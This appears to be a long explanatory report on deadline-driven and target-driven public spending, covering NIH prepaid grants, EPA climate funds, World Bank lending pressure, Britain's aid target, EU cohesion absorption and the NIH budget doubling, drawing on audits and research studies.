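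NIH committed about $2.1 billion in this way to new and competitively renewed research projects in 2025, up from $964 million in 2024. The number of competitive awards of all kinds fell by 19%. Moynihan (2025), in *Alert*, suggests that the practice may have begun as a good-faith effort by NIH staff to spend the budget in time, before the administration made it a policy. NIH's stated reason is that paying in advance leaves future budgets free for new projects.

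NIH's scientific reviewers kept scoring applications, and there is no finding that the research it funded in the rush was worse. With fewer awards to give, it may have set a higher bar for new projects. The harm fell on the applicants who missed out. In The Transmitter's *NIH awarded 37 percent fewer neuroscience-related grants in 2025* (2025), one person describes several well-scoring grants that had to wait until the next year, presumably because of the new rule.

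Paying in advance also takes away NIH's option to stop yearly payments if a project goes badly. But NIH rarely used that option, and grantees still have to file yearly progress reports, so the harm is probably modest. Nearly half of the prepaid awards in 2025 were small exploratory grants that last no more than two years.

NIH rushed to commit money late in the year again in fiscal 2026, this time after a government shutdown that lasted from 1 October to 11 November 2025. By the end of November, it had committed only about 5% of what it had by the same point in the two previous years. It then sped up, committing $6.6 billion in August 2026, almost a fifth of the year's $35.2 billion for outside research, and again committed everything before the deadline.

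This time, NIH used prepaid grants heavily from the first half of the year instead of turning to them at the last minute, and the pace stayed steady in the final three months. Congress had barred the agency from exceeding the 2025 amount, and the total came to about $1.9 billion, slightly less than in 2025. Competitive awards recovered to 15,680, which was 2% below the 2024 level.

The total number of grants kept falling, from roughly 64,000 in 2024 to 58,500 in 2025 and 56,600 in 2026. Some of that fall is probably due to how grants are counted, because a prepaid grant doesn't need a new award each year. Some of it is unrelated to deadlines. By late November 2025 the health department had terminated 977 NIH grants, worth $1.7 billion, under a presidential memo. Those cuts reflect what the administration wanted to fund, so they aren't evidence of how well NIH had chosen the projects.

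### The Greenhouse Gas Reduction Fund

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to commit a much larger sum. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 created the $27 billion Greenhouse Gas Reduction Fund, a "green bank" for clean energy, and gave the EPA until 30 September 2024 to commit the money. In August 2024 the EPA awarded $20 billion of it to just eight nonprofits, according to JURIST's *Divided federal appeals court says Trump administration wrongly terminated climate funds* (2026). The largest grant, $6.97 billion, went to Climate United Fund.

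One would expect an agency with a lot of money and a deadline to make a few enormous grants, but such grants also suited the programme's design. The nonprofits were to lend the money to smaller projects such as efficient buildings and clean transport. The EPA only had to choose the lenders by the deadline, and they could make the loans later.

In early 2025, under President Trump, the EPA froze the money and then cancelled the grants. Its head, Lee Zeldin, accused the nonprofits of mismanagement and possible fraud. The agency has also alleged conflicts of interest, unqualified recipients and weak government oversight. Any of these could result from hurried review, but the nonprofits deny wrongdoing and the allegations have fared badly in court. *Divided federal appeals court says Trump administration was wrong to terminate climate* (Phillis, 2026) reports that when a trial judge asked for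 evidence of fraud, the EPA gave none and shifted to broader concerns about oversight.

The court cases have mostly been about whether the government may cancel the grants, not whether the grants were good. In September 2025 a divided panel of three appeals judges sided with the EPA. On 4 August 2026 the full appeals court reversed that decision and rejected the attempt to reclaim the money "based solely on a policy disagreement" (Lawrence, 2026, *$20B in federal climate grants unblocked by appeals court*). The one-page decision upheld a preliminary order against the EPA, and the case continues.

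In 2025 Congress repealed the programme and took back any money that the EPA had not yet committed. Officials who expect their successors to oppose a programme also have a reason to sign grants before they leave office, whether or not the applications are ready. This pressure would exist even without a legal deadline, so rollover would not relieve it.

The grantees still can't use the disputed money. *EPA climate grant deal avoids Supreme Court emergency docket* (Guillén and Chemnick, 2026) reports that the two sides agreed to leave it frozen during the appeal. In November 2026 the administration asked the Supreme Court to let it cancel $16 billion of the grants (Phillis, 2026, *Trump wants the Supreme Court to let his EPA cancel billions*). As of 19 November, the justices had not said whether they would take the case. Because the EPA froze the money within months of awarding it, the nonprofits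 have had little chance to show whether the EPA chose them well.

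## What happened when aid agencies and EU regions were judged by how much they spent?

No law takes unlent money back from the World Bank at the end of the year, so any rush to lend there must have another cause. In February 1992 the Bank's president set up a task force, led by vice president Willi Wapenhans, to find out why so many of its projects were going wrong. The task force concluded that autumn that the Bank put too much emphasis on approving new loans and too little on the projects they paid for.

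The Bank judged 15% of the projects completed in 1981 to be failures, 30.5% of those completed in 1989 and 37.5% of those completed in 1991, according to Global Policy Forum, a group that monitors international institutions. The task force also looked at about 1,800 current projects in 113 countries, for which the Bank had lent $138 billion. The 37.5% doesn't cover these projects, which didn't have a final rating yet. But some critics combined the figures, including Multinational Monitor (1994), a magazine hostile to the Bank, which reported that more than a third of the Bank's $140 billion in projects were failing.

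Wapenhans blamed an "approval culture". Before the Bank approves a loan, its staff write an appraisal that includes a forecast of the project's economic return. Wapenhans found that these forecasts were increasingly optimistic and that staff saw the appraisal as marketing. Staff have a reason to be optimistic if a loan counts as a success on the day the board approves it, since the project may take years to fail. Careful review is also less useful if the reviewers rely on the same optimistic forecast. GAO, which reviewed the Bank's reforms for Congress in 1994, listed poor design, management and implementation as the immediate causes of the decline, and the preoccupation with lending as the underlying cause of all three.

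The approval culture probably can't explain the whole decline. Tendler had already found strong pressure to lend at the Bank in 1975, so that pressure would have had to grow a lot to more than double the failure rate between 1981 and 1991. Many borrowers also spent the 1980s in a debt crisis, and a project that depends on a government's budget or the price of an export crop may fail however well the Bank prepares it.

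### Do projects prepared in a hurry turn out worse?

In a paper on "pressure to lend" in the early 1990s, World Bank staff found that unsatisfactory projects had taken 12% more time and 18% more staff input than satisfactory ones. This is the opposite of what we would expect if pressure to lend did harm by cutting preparation short.

That doesn't show haste is harmless, because difficult projects take longer to prepare and are also more likely to fail. A dam that forces villages to move needs more preparation than a road repair. The paper also mentions a form of pressure unrelated to time. In Tanzania in the 1970s, the Bank lent in conditions where success was unlikely, and the staff in charge doubted their projects' prospects even though they weren't short of time.

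Christopher Kilby, an economist at Villanova University, found a way to separate the effects of rushed preparation from those of a project's difficulty. He first showed that politics affects how fast the Bank prepares a loan. The Bank approved loans sooner for countries that voted with the US on important matters at the UN General Assembly, held a temporary seat on the UN Security Council or had a director on the Bank's board, according to Devpolicy's *The political economy of project preparation* (2013). The Bank didn't publish when it began work on projects, so Kilby estimated preparation times indirectly.

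Kilby (2015), in *Assessing the impact of World Bank preparation on project outcomes*, calculated how long each project's preparation would have taken if only political factors like these had affected it, then compared those times with the projects' ratings. Projects with longer preparation were significantly more likely to be rated satisfactory, and the result held up when he changed the details of the analysis. The benefit depended on the state of the borrower's economy. *Assessing the contribution of donor agencies to aid effectiveness*, a working-paper version of the study, found a larger effect in countries with debt problems.

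Kilby's method works only if political favour affects a project's outcome solely through preparation time. A government that the US wants to please might also get loans for weaker projects, or face fewer consequences when it breaks the terms. Its projects would then fail more often even if the length of preparation made no difference. Still, his evidence is better than the Bank's own comparison, which did not adjust for project difficulty. But it concerns haste with a political cause, and haste caused by lending targets might do more or less harm.

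Staff time matters after approval too. *Supervision and Performance* (Kilby 2000) found that Bank projects did better when staff supervised them closely early on, and that the gains from extra supervision far outweighed the cost. Kilby took this as a sign that the Bank was biased towards lending, because if it had cared only about results, it would already have moved staff from preparing new loans to supervising old ones.

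### What changed at the Bank

The first improvement came in fiscal 1992. The World Bank reported that its current projects were doing somewhat better than the year before, largely because regional offices had restructured, cancelled or closed poor performers. That was a good use of staff time, but it didn't show that the new loans were any better.

The World Bank responded to the Wapenhans report with an action plan, which it described in a public booklet, *Getting Results* (1993). Thirty years later, the Bank's evaluators called the report arguably the most influential evaluation in the Bank's history and traced many of the Bank's main quality checks back to the report.

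Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank gets failing grade on 'results'* (2005) summarises an evaluation from more than a decade after the Wapenhans report. Staff still had little guidance on setting objectives and tracking whether projects met them, and three out of four of the Bank's sector strategies were less than satisfactory. The evaluators thought the Bank's culture and incentives would be harder to fix than these problems.

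The Environmental Defense Fund complained in *CSIS Study Critical Of World Bank, Other Development Banks* that a later reorganisation had sped up loan preparation and given more power to country managers, who were under the most pressure to approve loans. The group was campaigning against the Bank, so its account isn't neutral, but it fits the Center for Global Development's description of managers preoccupied with the board's vote. The Bank seems to have added most of its checks before that vote, when staff were already busiest.

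### Britain's 0.7% target

In 2010 the British government promised to spend 0.7% of national income on aid from 2013 onwards, the share that the UN recommends for developed countries. The *International Development (Official Development Assistance Target) Act 2015* made this a legal duty for each calendar year. A minister who misses the target only has to explain the failure to Parliament.

The National Audit Office's *Managing the Official Development Assistance target* (2015) looked at how the Department for International Development, which then ran most British aid, met the target of 0.7% of national income in 2013. The department had to reach the target without going much over it, but didn't know exactly how much money that was. Statisticians don't finalise a year's national income until well after the year ends, and they were also changing how they calculated it, so the department couldn't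 report its final result for 2013 until autumn 2014. British aid came to £12.1 billion in 2015, so a 1% revision to national income would have moved the target by about £120 million.

The department also had two year-ends to manage, because the target follows the calendar year and government budgets run from April to March. It added some activities to its 2013 plans at short notice and put others off until 2014. Decisions like these depend on the date and have little to do with a project's quality. The target had also raised the department's budget by a third while other departments were cutting theirs, according to Ugwumadu (2015), in *UK aid spending target 'a financial management challenge', say auditors*.

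Promissory notes made the target easier to hit. A donor gives an international fund a written promise to pay, and the full amount counts as aid that year even if the fund doesn't draw the cash until later. These notes made up 19.8% of British aid in 2015, or about £2.4 billion, according to the National Audit Office's *Managing the Official Development Assistance target* (2017). The fund can choose projects at its own pace, so the target puts less pressure on those choices.

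The government also gave more of the money to other departments. By 2015, 14 departments and funds were spending aid money, and auditors expected the main department's share of aid spending to fall from 80.5% to 70% by 2020. The Treasury used evidence to decide who got the money but did not fully assess whether each department could handle the increase, according to Public Finance Focus' *UK auditors raise concerns on aid spending rigour*. Any loss of quality would probably show up in projects run by departments new to aid. But the auditors didn't compare the results of rushed projects with those of other projects, so it isn't clear how much the target reduced the value of the aid.

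A target of this kind can also force sudden cuts. When the pandemic shrank the economy in 2020, the government had to cut aid in a hurry to avoid spending well over 0.7%. It lowered the target to 0.5% the next year.

### How the EU takes back unspent regional money

About a third of the EU budget goes to cohesion policy, which aims to narrow the gap between rich and poor regions. The EU set aside €346 billion for it for 2007 to 2013. Each country got a fixed share in advance and divided it among programmes, such as one for transport in Hungary or one for Sicily. The EU could take money back under a rule known as "n+2".

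1. Each year, the European Commission commits one slice of a programme's seven-year budget.
2. A town, firm or agency carries out an approved project and pays the bills.
3. The national authorities repay the EU's and the country's shares of the cost, then send the Commission a claim.
4. The Commission pays the EU's share, and that money counts as absorbed.
5. If advances and claims don't cover the whole slice within two years, the EU takes back the rest.

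If a programme was allocated €100 million for 2010 and its advances and claims added up to only €80 million by the end of 2012, it lost the other €20 million. Fifteen countries, mostly newer members, had a third year for some annual allocations, and in the 2014 to 2020 period every country had three years.

The EU's two-year grace period is much more generous than the US rule. Going by Liebman and Mahoney's estimates for grace periods of a few months, it should have removed most of the pressure. But late starts used up most of the extra time. The EU adopted the rules for 2007 to 2013 only six months before the period began, and the Commission approved 91% of the programmes between July and December 2007. Most countries were also still spending money from the previous period until June 2009. With two years left to spend the 2007 to 2013 money, the Commission had paid out less than two-thirds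 of it.

A country also has more at stake than a US agency does, because when Romania loses part of its EU funding, most of the money goes back to taxpayers in other countries. A Romanian minister may have good reason to prefer a poor project to none, even though Europeans as a whole would be better off without the project.

### How countries spent the rest in time

The European Court of Auditors, which audits the EU's budget, examined 20 programmes in seven countries for its special report 17/2018, on how the Commission and national governments handled the final years of the 2007 to 2013 period. Its auditors visited four of those countries, the Czech Republic, Hungary, Italy and Romania.

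In November 2014, about 13 months before the spending deadline, the Commission set up a task force to help the countries that were slowest to spend their funds. Absorption rose sharply as a result, according to the auditors' figures.

| Country | December 2014 | December 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Slovakia | 61.7% | 87.6% |
| Czech Republic | 64.4% | 85.3% |
| Bulgaria | 68.0% | 87.5% |
| Italy | 63.8% | 79.9% |
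| Romania | 62.1% | 77.0% |
| Hungary | 76.1% | 88.4% |

By early 2018 the EU average had reached 97.2%, and only €4.4 billion remained unused. Part of the rise was normal, because bills for long building projects arrive towards the end. But the auditors found that countries had also used several methods that increased the amount counted as spent without achieving much more.

One way to raise the absorption rate was to ask the EU to pay a larger share of the cost. If the EU pays half, a programme has to spend €100 million on projects to draw €50 million. At 75%, the programme has to spend only about €67 million. The new share also applied to bills the country had already sent in, so the absorption rate jumped at once. Eight of the 20 programmes did this and cut their national contributions by a total of €4.8 billion, including €2.2 billion in Sicily's programme. Unless the governments spent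 the savings on the same goals, the EU money paid for fewer projects than planned.

Countries could also claim EU money for finished projects instead of new ones. A government that had already paid for a road or a sewer from its own budget could add it to the EU programme and claim the money back. The countries the auditors visited identified about €1 billion of such spending, and the true total was probably much higher because governments didn't have to report it. The EU money may well have changed nothing in these cases, since the projects would have gone ahead without it. The country still gained if its government spent the money it saved on something useful, but nobody had judged that use against the programme's goals.

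Some governments paid contractors early. The Commission regards advances of 10 to 40% of a contract's value as normal. A Czech environment programme allowed advances of up to 90% in 2014 and 2015, without supporting invoices, and 100% after November 2015. Other governments paid money into loan funds, which let the country claim it from the EU before any firm had borrowed it. About 8% of the capital in these funds, or €0.9 billion, was still unused in March 2017.

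Nineteen of the 20 programmes also changed their plans more than once, often to move money to projects that could spend it faster. Hungary raised its energy efficiency budget from €131 million to €643 million but didn't raise its target for energy saved, which it had cut in 2012 from 11 petajoules a year to 2.7. On paper, the cost of each petajoule saved rose from about €12 million to €238 million. The original target may have been far too ambitious, so the true fall in value was probably much smaller. But after the change, no one could use the target to tell whether the extra money was doing any good.

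One way of avoiding the loss of unspent money did little harm. Nine programmes split large projects into two phases and finished them with money from the next period, which worked like rollover. This protected €4.5 billion that countries might otherwise have lost or spent on quicker projects.

Rule-breaking did not increase overall. The auditors' lowest estimate of the error rate, the share of spending that broke the rules, fell from 11% in 2007 and 2008 to 3.1% in 2016. They credited better national controls and the Commission's greater readiness to stop payments, although they found errors in the finished projects that countries had added late. Auditors who checked only whether spending was legal would therefore have seen improvement while countries were claiming money for sewers they had already built.

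In its review of 2013, the European Court of Auditors called the lack of attention to results a "fundamental flaw" in much of the EU budget. Henri Grethen, who led a later audit, warned in *Using Cohesion funds money should not become an end in itself* (2018) that hurried spending can become a goal in itself. National governments agreed in the Council of the European Union's *Special Report No 17/2018 by the European Court of Auditors* (2018) that absorption, or using up the allocated funds, can't be an aim in itself.

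The Commission partly disagreed. It argued that the measures needed no special check on results because they were all legal and fitted the programmes' existing goals, and that a programme lasting a decade must be able to change its plans. The second point is a good one, since a plan from 2007 couldn't have allowed for the financial crisis. But eight of the 20 programmes made two changes less than five months apart, and it's hard to believe that local needs shifted so quickly. The auditors didn't measure whether the late projects did worse than earlier ones, but they showed that the task force's advice to countries covered absorption and legality, but not how to get better results.

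### When extra regional money stops adding growth

Some regions may have had more money than they could use well even without a deadline. In *Too much of a good thing?*, Becker, Egger and von Ehrlich (2010) studied the growth of EU regions with 150,000 to 800,000 people in 1994 to 1999 and 2000 to 2006. EU transfers were about 0.002% of GDP a year in Coburg, Germany, and 29% in the poorest region, in Greece.

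Poor regions get more money and may also grow at a different rate for other reasons, so simply comparing their growth with that of other regions would be misleading. Becker and colleagues used each region's income, employment, mix of industries and population density, and its country's voting power in the EU, to predict how much money it would get. They then compared regions that were predicted to get similar amounts but received different ones, to estimate how growth varied with the amount received.

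They found that an extra euro of transfers added more than a euro to a region's GDP until transfers reached about 0.4% of regional GDP a year. Between 0.4% and 1.3%, an extra euro still added something, but less than a euro. Above 1.3%, they found no further gain. About 36% of the regions that got money were above 0.4%, and 18% were above 1.3%.

The money often went where it would do the least good. Regions with an income per person below 75% of the EU average qualified for the largest transfers, which came to about 2% of GDP a year, well above the upper turning point. An earlier study by Becker and colleagues had found that the same transfers raised growth, with each euro adding as much as €1.20 to GDP. Both results can be true, because the first euros may add enough to GDP to make the average return good even if the last ones add nothing.

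The 1.3% figure is the point beyond which Becker and colleagues couldn't rule out that extra money had no effect. They didn't show that it had none. Estimates for very large transfers are less certain because few regions received them. The method also can't account for differences between regions that aren't in the data, such as how honest local government is. Growth isn't the money's only purpose, since a sewage plant can be worth building even if it adds nothing to GDP.

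Their results help explain what a deadline does, though they don't isolate the effect of haste, since returns would fall anyway if regions funded their best projects first. Becker and colleagues argued in *Regional transfers in Europe* (2015) that some poorer countries gained less than expected because they lacked the technology and institutions to use the money well. A task force can help raise a country's absorption rate within a year, but building this absorptive capacity takes much longer.

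### Paying for milestones instead of costs

The EU tried a different system in 2021, when it created the Recovery and Resilience Facility. The facility pays governments grants and loans when they reach agreed steps in a national plan. A step can be a milestone, such as passing a law, or a numerical target, such as how many homes are renovated. Governments have to prove that they reached the step, but they don't have to submit bills. Many of the methods that countries used in 2015 would achieve little under this system. For example, paying a builder a larger advance would not help a government meet a target for finished buildings.

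The new system still had a deadline. Governments had to complete every step by 31 August 2026 and make their last claims by 30 September, and the Commission has to make all payments by 31 December. The claims cover the full €360 billion in grants and €213 billion in loans, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's €573b recovery fund nears completion as final requests submitted* (2026). The total was about €650 billion in 2025, but governments later gave up part of the loans while keeping almost all the grants. They had little reason to borrow just to use up their allocation, because they would have to repay the money.

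In September 2026 the Commission received 21 final requests for money from the EU's pandemic recovery facility. They were worth €105.4 billion and covered 1,539 milestones and targets, about a quarter of the total for a programme that had been running for more than five years. By 7 October the Commission had paid out €450 billion and approved 4,082 milestones and targets, while 1,899 were still under assessment, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pandemic recovery facility hits €450 billion milestone* (2026). It had less than three months to assess the remaining 1,899, nearly a third of the programme's total, which works out at more than 20 a day, including weekends.

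Governments also rewrote their plans as the deadline approached. In June 2025 the Commission urged them to drop measures they couldn't finish in time and suggested other uses for the money, such as capital for national development banks. Providing this capital can meet a milestone long before any firm gets a loan, much as payments into loan funds counted as absorbed in the previous decade.

Hungary was the most extreme late case. EU finance ministers approved its new plan in mid-July 2026, which opened the way to about €6.5 billion in grants and €3.5 billion in loans, according to the Hungarian news report *Végrehajtási határidejéhez érkezett az uniós helyreállítási alap* (Ancsy, 2026). Hungary had about six weeks left to complete the plan's steps, because the Commission could not count new measures or accept changes to any plan after 31 August. The steps included stronger rules against corruption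 and more transparent public purchasing. These may do more lasting good than another road, and parliament can pass a law in a few weeks. But a plan approved so late has to consist mostly of things that a government can finish quickly or has already begun.

In a review published in May 2025, before the final rush, the European Court of Auditors concluded that the facility paid for progress in carrying out plans, with little information about results and none about the measures' actual costs. A government could therefore meet a target for much less than the agreed payment without the Commission knowing. A fixed price does reward governments for keeping costs down, but it is a good deal for the EU only if the price was sensible and the target worthwhile from the start. Governments drew up their plans in a hurry in 2021, when the aim was to get money into their economies fast.

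Paying for milestones seems to have moved the pressure more than it removed it. Governments no longer gained by running up bills in the last year, which is an improvement, and some gave up loans they didn't need. But the pressure shifted to writing the milestones, where a government does best by promising things it is sure to finish, and to the Commission's final checks. Staged research funding would have the same weakness if grantees chose easy stages.

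The final payments will give some indication of how strict those checks are. The facility ends on 31 December, so a government that misses a step cannot complete it in a later round, and if officials refuse a claim, the government loses that money permanently.

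## What happens to research when its budget jumps?

Money for research is hard to spend quickly, because much of it pays people who take years to train. *Estimating the Economic Effects of Federally Funded R&D*, a Congressional Budget Office working paper (Campbell, Nelson and colleagues, 2026), estimates that labour accounts for 54% of US non-defence research money and that agencies take up to seven years to pay out all of a year's funding.

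The closest precedent for a fast-growing research field is the doubling of the NIH budget, from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003. A bipartisan group in Congress wanted the doubling to take ten years, but the Clinton administration chose five. Growth then slowed abruptly to 3% in 2004 and 2.2% in 2005, and the budget did not rise in 2006 or 2007.

Freeman and Van Reenen (2009) studied the growth in NIH's budget in *What if Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* because politicians were proposing to do the same for physics and engineering. After adjusting for consumer prices, they found that the budget grew by 76% in five years, compared with 40% in the decade before. By 2007 it was 6.6% below its 2004 peak.

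Their figures for the R01, the standard NIH grant for a scientist's own project, show what happened to applicants.

| | 1998 | 2003 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 20,483 | 24,702 | 29,221 |
| Awards | 6,327 | 7,450 | 6,061 |
| Success rate, all applicants | 31% | 30% | 21% |
| Success rate, first-time applicants | 23% | 21% | 15% |

During the rise, awards grew about as fast as applications, so NIH doesn't seem to have used the money to fund a larger share of them, though the extra applications may have been weaker. It spent more of the increase on larger grants than on additional ones. Between 1997 and 2003, the number of awards for new projects rose by 30%, while their average value rose by 59%, from about $217,000 to $345,000.

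Labs used the money to hire postdocs, researchers with a PhD who work on temporary contracts under a senior scientist. The number of postdocs in the biological sciences grew by 18%, while the number of scientists running biomedical labs barely changed.

It's hard to tell how much extra science the money bought. Freeman and Van Reenen found no clear evidence that it raised output. The number of papers US biomedical labs published each year grew at a steady rate, and biology and medicine didn't increase their share of American scientific papers. But paper counts don't measure quality, and nobody knows how many papers there would have been without the doubling. Freeman and Van Reenen concluded only that the evidence fits the idea that a slower rise would have produced more.

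### When the growth stopped

Applications to NIH rose another 18% in the three years after 2003, while the agency cut the number of awards by 19%. In 2006 it made fewer R01 awards than in 1998, despite having almost twice the budget.

The cut in awards caused about half of the fall in the success rate, from 30% in 2003 to 21% in 2006. If NIH had kept making 7,450 awards a year, the 29,221 applicants of 2006 would have had a 25% chance. The rest of the fall came from growth in applications, partly because scientists applied more often when their chances got worse. Freeman and Van Reenen explain this with a model in which each scientist wants one grant and can submit up to two proposals. The very best submit one because they are almost sure to win. When awards become scarcer, some good scientists who would have submitted one proposal submit two to protect their labs.

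Winners of grants for new projects had applied an average of 1.7 times in 2003 and 2.1 times in 2007. In 2006, 7.9% of first applications for such grants succeeded, down from 17%, and a scientist who had to revise and resubmit might lose a year. Scientists writing second proposals also have less time to review other people's.

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds most academic research outside medicine, had the same problem with a smaller budget increase. Between 1997 and 2006 it raised its average award by 72% but the number of awards by only 13%, hoping that scientists with larger grants would spend less time on proposals. Instead, applications rose by 58% and the success rate fell from 30% to 21%.

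Alberts, Kirschner and colleagues (2014), in *Rescuing US biomedical research from its systemic flaws*, blame the crisis in biomedical research on a belief, going back to the 1940s, that research budgets would always grow. Universities acted on that belief because NIH made growth cheap for them. A university can charge part of a professor's salary to a grant, and NIH then adds a payment for indirect costs such as administration and buildings. These payments average about 42% of a grant's direct costs, so charging $100,000 of salary to a grant would typically bring in another $42,000. Universities can also count interest on loans for new labs as an indirect cost.

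As NIH's budget grew, universities created many posts that depended on grants ("soft money"). When the growth ended, thousands of professors were competing for their own salaries as well as for research funds. By 2014 NIH had at least 25% less to spend than in 2003 after inflation, and its success rate for grant applications had fallen to the low teens. Alberts and colleagues think this made science more cautious, because applicants proposed work that was sure to succeed and reviewers preferred it. They offer little direct evidence, though caution is a plausible response to such odds.

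The doubling didn't cause all of these problems. The number of postdocs had been growing quickly since the early 1980s, and scientists were already waiting longer for their first grant. Congress also cut the NIH budget in 2013. But NIH didn't use its richest years to correct the imbalance between trainees and permanent jobs, and the boom added more trainees.

### A second chance for refused proposals

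The Recovery Act, the stimulus law of February 2009, gave NIH an extra $10.4 billion, more than a third of a normal year's budget. NIH had to commit the money within two years and was told to start spending it as quickly as possible. It estimated that the money created or saved about 50,000 jobs.

NIH committed some of its Recovery Act money by inviting new proposals. It received more than 20,000 applications for its Challenge Grants, about four-fifths as many as it had received for R01 grants in all of 2003. It made 892 awards, so fewer than one application in twenty succeeded. Reviewers had to judge every application to give out $429 million, about 4% of the Recovery Act money.

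NIH also funded proposals that it had recently refused for lack of money, though reviewers had scored them well in the ordinary competitions of 2008 and 2009. It announced the plan on 3 April 2009, the first projects began on 1 May, and it eventually funded 4,497 of these proposals for $1.73 billion. The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), one of NIH's 27 institutes and centres, planned to fund R01 applications ranked from the 15.1 to the 25th percentile, according to NHLBI. It chose those that could make significant progress with a two-year grant.

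This budget increase created an unusually clean experiment, because reviewers had scored the proposals before anyone knew the money was coming. NIH then funded proposals with weaker scores. In terms of the earlier selection formula, the funded share of applicants rose while the accuracy of review stayed the same.

Park, Lee and Kim (2014), in *Project Selection in NIH*, compared 2,790 of these rescued projects with 9,866 that NIH had funded from its regular budget under the same calls for proposals. They measured quality by the number of citations to each project's most cited paper. The rescued projects had 9.9% fewer citations, and 13.8% fewer per dollar. The gap was mostly among R01s, with little difference among the smaller grants for pilot and exploratory work.

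The gap was wider among the most cited papers. Among projects that had published at least one paper, rescued projects were 2.2 percentage points less likely to have one in the most cited 5% of the sample. About 6% of regular projects had one, so this was roughly a third less likely for rescued projects. If a few papers account for most of the value of research, the fall of a tenth in typical citations understates the loss. After allowing for the call for proposals, Park and colleagues found that rescued projects were no more likely than regular ones to produce nothing.

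The difference almost disappeared when Park and colleagues adjusted for features of the projects and their teams, but that doesn't show that the rescued projects were just as good. The strongest of these features was team size, measured by counting the authors on a project's papers. A project that goes well publishes more papers and so has more authors, so the adjustment probably removed some of the difference they were trying to measure.

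### Why another study found no difference

Danthi, Wu and colleagues (2015), in *Citation impact of NHLBI R01 grants*, compared 165 new R01 grants that the heart institute could fund only because of the Recovery Act with 458 that had met its normal cut-off in 2009. They counted citations to all of each grant's papers up to May 2014 and adjusted for subject, type of article and year.

The median rescued grant received $1.03 million and lasted 3.0 years, compared with $1.87 million and 4.9 years for the normal grants. Rescued grants produced about 6.0 papers each, and normal grants about 8.5. But per million dollars, the median citation score was 2.15 for the rescued grants and 2.03 for the normal ones, a difference that could easily be chance.

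Much of the disagreement probably comes from how the two studies counted costs. Park and colleagues left out the yearly payments NIH makes after a grant's first year. Their average regular project cost about $364,000, far below the $1.87 million that a typical regular R01 received at the heart institute. The choice of grants can't explain the disagreement, since Park and colleagues found their gap among R01s, the only kind Danthi and colleagues studied.

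Suppose two grants each pay about $350,000 a year, one for three years and the other for five. If a researcher counts only the first year's payment, they appear to cost the same, although the longer one costs two-thirds more. Any papers from its later years are then counted without the money that funded them. Only 35% of the regular projects in Park and colleagues' sample were due to end within two years, compared with 97% of the rescued ones, so this mistake favours the regular projects. The estimate that rescued projects produced 13.8% fewer citations per dollar is therefore too high, perhaps by a lot. The gap per project also partly reflects the regular projects' extra time and money.

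Danthi and colleagues' result also has weaknesses. With only 165 rescued grants and very uneven scores, they could have missed a 10% difference. Counting citations per dollar may also favour short grants, because a lab can publish papers early in a grant from work it had already started. Total citations reflect a steady flow of useful papers, but the most cited paper is a better guide to breakthroughs, and the rescued projects did worst on that measure.

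A third study compared small firms that received NIH grants to develop health products. Gowder reports that the 479 regular winners did about as well as, or only slightly better than, the 19 that NIH added with Recovery Act money. Nineteen firms are too few to support a strong conclusion.

The evidence suggests that NIH lost a little quality by going further down its list, and perhaps more among the rare outstanding projects. The loss at the cut-off may be even smaller, because both of the larger studies compared the rescued projects with all regular projects, including the best. NIH also had a long queue of good proposals that reviewers had already ranked, because only about 17% of new proposals succeeded in 2009 and 2010. Few funders have such a queue, and those without one would have to find and review new projects before the deadline.

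### How much of the money goes into pay?

Extra money can also raise the price of research when funders compete for too few researchers. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, argued that this happens because few people can quickly become physicists.

Goolsbee tested this with US survey data on scientists' earnings. Government research spending raised pay significantly, especially for physicists and aeronautical engineers, who did much of the defence work. Mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who had little to do with defence, did not get this rise, according to Forbes ASAP's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999). This contrast makes it less likely that a strong economy was raising both pay and research budgets.

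Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what government research money achieves may be 30 to 50% too high. If so, when the usual method finds 130 to 150 units of extra research, the true figure would be 100, and about a quarter to a third of the apparent gain would be higher pay. The *Forbes ASAP* column reported that most of the money went into salaries, but Goolsbee wrote only of "a significant fraction". Private companies also lose, because they have to pay their scientists more without getting any of the government's money.

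The NIH doubling gives a smaller figure. Biomedical research prices rose faster than consumer prices, so Freeman and Van Reenen calculate that the budget grew 66% after adjusting for research prices, compared with 76% after adjusting for consumer prices. Rising research prices therefore absorbed about an eighth of the increase, and some of that price rise might have happened without the doubling. Labs could recruit abroad, which probably kept wages down. Much of the growth in postdocs came from foreign-born scientists, about half of whom had trained outside the US.

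Higher pay can draw newcomers into a field, but a PhD student who starts when pay rises may finish after the boom has ended, as many did at NIH.

Estimates of the returns to research suggest that even a badly timed budget increase can be much better than none. In *The Returns to Government R&D* (2023), Fieldhouse and Mertens used major changes since the Second World War in the research budgets of five US agencies to estimate returns of 140 to 210% on non-defence research. They measured the effect on business productivity, so their estimate already allows for money lost to higher pay. Campbell and colleagues modelled an extra $30 billion a year for ten years, which would raise the government's non-defence research spending by about a third from its 2024 level. Each extra dollar would add $3.57 to $3.82 to GDP over 30 years, according to Conversable Economist's *How Much Does Federal R&D Pay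 Off?* (2026). These estimates can't show how much more a gradual increase would have achieved.

### Losses from the rise and losses from the stop

Some of the damage from the doubling came from its speed alone, through rising prices and disruption. Building a lab takes managers away from research to hire and train staff. Freeman and Van Reenen assume that building five labs at once is more than five times as disruptive as building one. In the simplest version of this assumption, disruption rises with the square of the number of labs built in a year, so building five in one year causes 25 units of disruption, while building one a year for five years causes 5. A funder who wants results early might accept some of the extra disruption.

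The fall in success rates, the repeated applications and the shortage of jobs appeared only after the growth stopped. But a fast rise makes a painful stop almost inevitable, even if nobody cuts the budget. Freeman and Van Reenen show why with a formula that economists use for factories and machines:

scientists this year = newcomers + (1 − share who leave) × scientists last year

Suppose a field has 1,000 scientists and 5% leave each year, so it needs 50 newcomers a year to stay the same size. A funder decides to expand it to 1,500 scientists in five years. The field must add 100 scientists a year as well as replace those who leave, which takes 150 newcomers in the first year and 170 in the fifth. Once it reaches 1,500, it needs only 75 a year, so more than half of the openings for newcomers disappear just as the students who joined during the boom finish their training.

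If the funder spread the growth over 20 years instead, the field would need about 99 newcomers in the last year of growth and 75 a year afterwards. Openings would fall by a quarter, and fewer people would have planned their careers around the boom.

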